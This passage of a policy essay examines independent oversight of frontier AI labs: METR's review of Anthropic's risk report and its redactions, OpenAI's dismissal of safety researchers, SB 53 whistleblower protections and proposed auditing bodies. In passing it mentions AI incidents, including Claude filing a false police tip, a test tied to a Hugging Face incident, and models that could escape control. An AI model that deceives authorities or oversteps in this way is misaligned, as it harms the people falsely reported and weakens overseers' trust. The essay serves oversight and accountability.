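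The redactions have a serious justification, since an inquiry into whether AI is advancing too fast should not publish instructions for advancing faster. But they also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be its most alarming finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that redaction and suggests that Congress ask for the full report. Legislators, or a second evaluator bound by confidentiality, could check METR's reasoning without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals.

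METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. An earlier METR review, published on 20 October, had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

Anthropic also influenced which questions METR examined. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been innocent, but that split would be good evidence of a company's priorities, and an auditor is less independent than the list of interviews suggests if its client can cancel a question.

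One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. Few people can do such evaluations, and the labs want to hire many of them, so the problem will recur. Disclosure and review by a second person seem a sensible way to handle it.

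METR's access was most useful for assessing Anthropic's account of its own progress. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa, who runs a consultancy, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

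In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording may have been defensible as a best guess, but it was flawed because it left out the doubt, and only someone who had read both versions could notice the omission.

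On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's publication five days earlier may have hastened the announcement. But Cotra quotes an earlier filing in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so the company might have made the announcement without METR.

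Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks criticising redactions could put its future access to companies at risk. METR's history with Anthropic is mildly reassuring. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic did not shut METR out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with desks and company equipment. Anthropic might have been less patient with an evaluator that lacked METR's reputation.

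### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who need to talk to a company's staff depend on those staff feeling free to speak. On or about 1 October 2026, two days after its president signed the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Part of Korbak's job had been to liaise with an outside evaluator that examined the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI's stated reason was that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers deny this, and wrote in a joint letter that they did not believe they had ever gone beyond "the mandates of our jobs" in dealing with outsiders. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's e-mail that OpenAI's IT staff had mistakenly left available to her, and that she reported it within minutes. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because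 he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

These statements appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026). The writers are not neutral, since they say they have worked inside a frontier lab and help AI whistleblowers. They regard the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous, and complain that OpenAI later repeated its accusation without giving further evidence.

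OpenAI could have a good case that it can't easily publish. A lab whose models can break into other companies' computers has to control its secrets, and proving that somebody mishandled a document may require describing the document. The researchers could also have a good case. Korbak's work included passing information to evaluators, and a person in that position may honestly misjudge what they are allowed to share. The accounts differ enough that OpenAI's one sentence may cover three separate disputes with different answers.

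To judge whether OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers in retaliation, an investigator would need the written procedures, a list of what each researcher shared and with whom, and some idea of how OpenAI had treated similar lapses by staff outside safety. If an engineer who forwarded a product plan got only a warning, dismissing a safety researcher for something comparable would look like retaliation. OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger if it had dismissed the engineer too.

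Whoever is right, other employees will have concluded that talking to evaluators is risky, which raises c in the earlier formula for when a reviewer objects. An AI company could lower c by listing in advance what staff may discuss with an evaluator and promising not to punish honest mistakes that they report promptly. Without such a promise, even an evaluator given a million documents may find staff guarded in interviews.

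### What whistleblower law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers, or from silencing them by contract. It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act.

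Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the employee who made a report monthly updates and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. If someone at OpenAI had used a channel like this, their warning might have bypassed a busy manager.

The act leaves much uncovered. Its special protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who overheard something or a contractor who ran the tests would have to rely on another law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The list of people an employee may tell does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

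The Larkfield tester who knows that the summary left out the one-hour limit may have to rely on showing that Larkfield broke the act, because an attack on one hospital supplier might not reach the threshold for catastrophe. That could be possible, since a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. If Larkfield's published framework requires extra safeguards for a model that solves ten tasks, hiding the eleventh is arguably a breach. If that rule appears only in an internal policy, the tester's position is much weaker.

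Insofar as the OpenAI dispute concerns conversations with outside safety organisations, SB 53 probably would not help the researchers, because it does not protect disclosures to those organisations. A company can therefore promise to work with independent evaluators and still dismiss an employee for telling one of them too much, unless another law or a contract prevents it.

Other laws partly fill this gap. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the government or a superior, but many risky decisions about AI break no law. EU whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. They also protect contractors and, under strict conditions, people who go public. In the US, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from June 2026, has a subtitle on independent verification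 and whistleblower protections.

Legal protection also comes late. An employee who wins a retaliation case may have gone two years without a salary, in a field with only a handful of large employers. Disclosures can be wrong too, because someone who sees one alarming test result may not know that a colleague reran the test properly the next day. Disclosures are therefore most useful as a reason for someone with wider access to investigate.

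### Who could check the auditor

One proposal is to create a body that oversees AI auditors. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to set standards for audits of listed companies and inspect the firms that carry them out. An AI equivalent could decide who is qualified, forbid auditors to review controls they helped to design, and check a sample of their audits. It would need better measurement methods than now exist, and its qualification rules could shut out small nonprofits such as METR in favour of large firms that have more certificates but know less about AI.

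Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has instead proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokers fund it, and it polices them under government supervision. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed such a body, which would test advanced models before release. The companies would bring expertise and money, but they would also have a strong incentive to influence its standards. If the body both tested the models and checked the quality of the tests, someone outside it would have to review its work.

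Pooled funding addresses the auditor's fear of losing a fee. Each lab would pay a levy according to its size, and a separate organisation would pay the auditors. This would help with commercial firms, but it would have done little for METR, which took no fee from Anthropic. METR depends on access, and a company that pays into a pool can still decline a request or keep an evaluator out next year. Pooled funding for AI audits therefore probably needs to come with a legal duty to let the auditors in. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require frontier labs to embed outside evaluators.

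Random assignment goes further, because a company can't pick the most agreeable auditor and auditors have no future contract to win by going easy on it. But it needs a large enough pool of auditors, and Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, which few organisations could manage. If there were only three qualified evaluators, a lab that disliked one would soon be assigned it again and could hope to win it over. A newly assigned team might also need weeks to learn how the company works. Assigning an evaluator at random for a single three-year term, with no renewal, would keep some of its knowledge of the company and remove most of the temptation to please it.

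An independent body could also investigate AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes. The board is separate from the agency that regulates aviation, can demand records and testimony, and publishes its findings. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical knowledge but don't write the conclusions. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which should make it somewhat easier for people to be candid.

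A body with these powers could have asked OpenAI's on-call staff why they let the test continue on 27 June, a question outside the terms that METR accepted for the Hugging Face investigation. Much of Cotra's objection doesn't apply to such a body, because working out what happened in one incident, though hard, doesn't require a settled method for predicting whether a future model will escape control. An investigator may therefore be easier to set up soon than a full system of audits, although it can act only after something has gone wrong.

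An outside investigator also has to hear about the incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the period starts when they discover it, and Anthropic had the record of Claude's false police tip for 72 days before anyone noticed. An employee may notice an incident sooner. If Congress created such an investigator, it could add the investigator to those whom employees and contractors may safely tell, and let the investigator decide whether the danger was large enough to matter.
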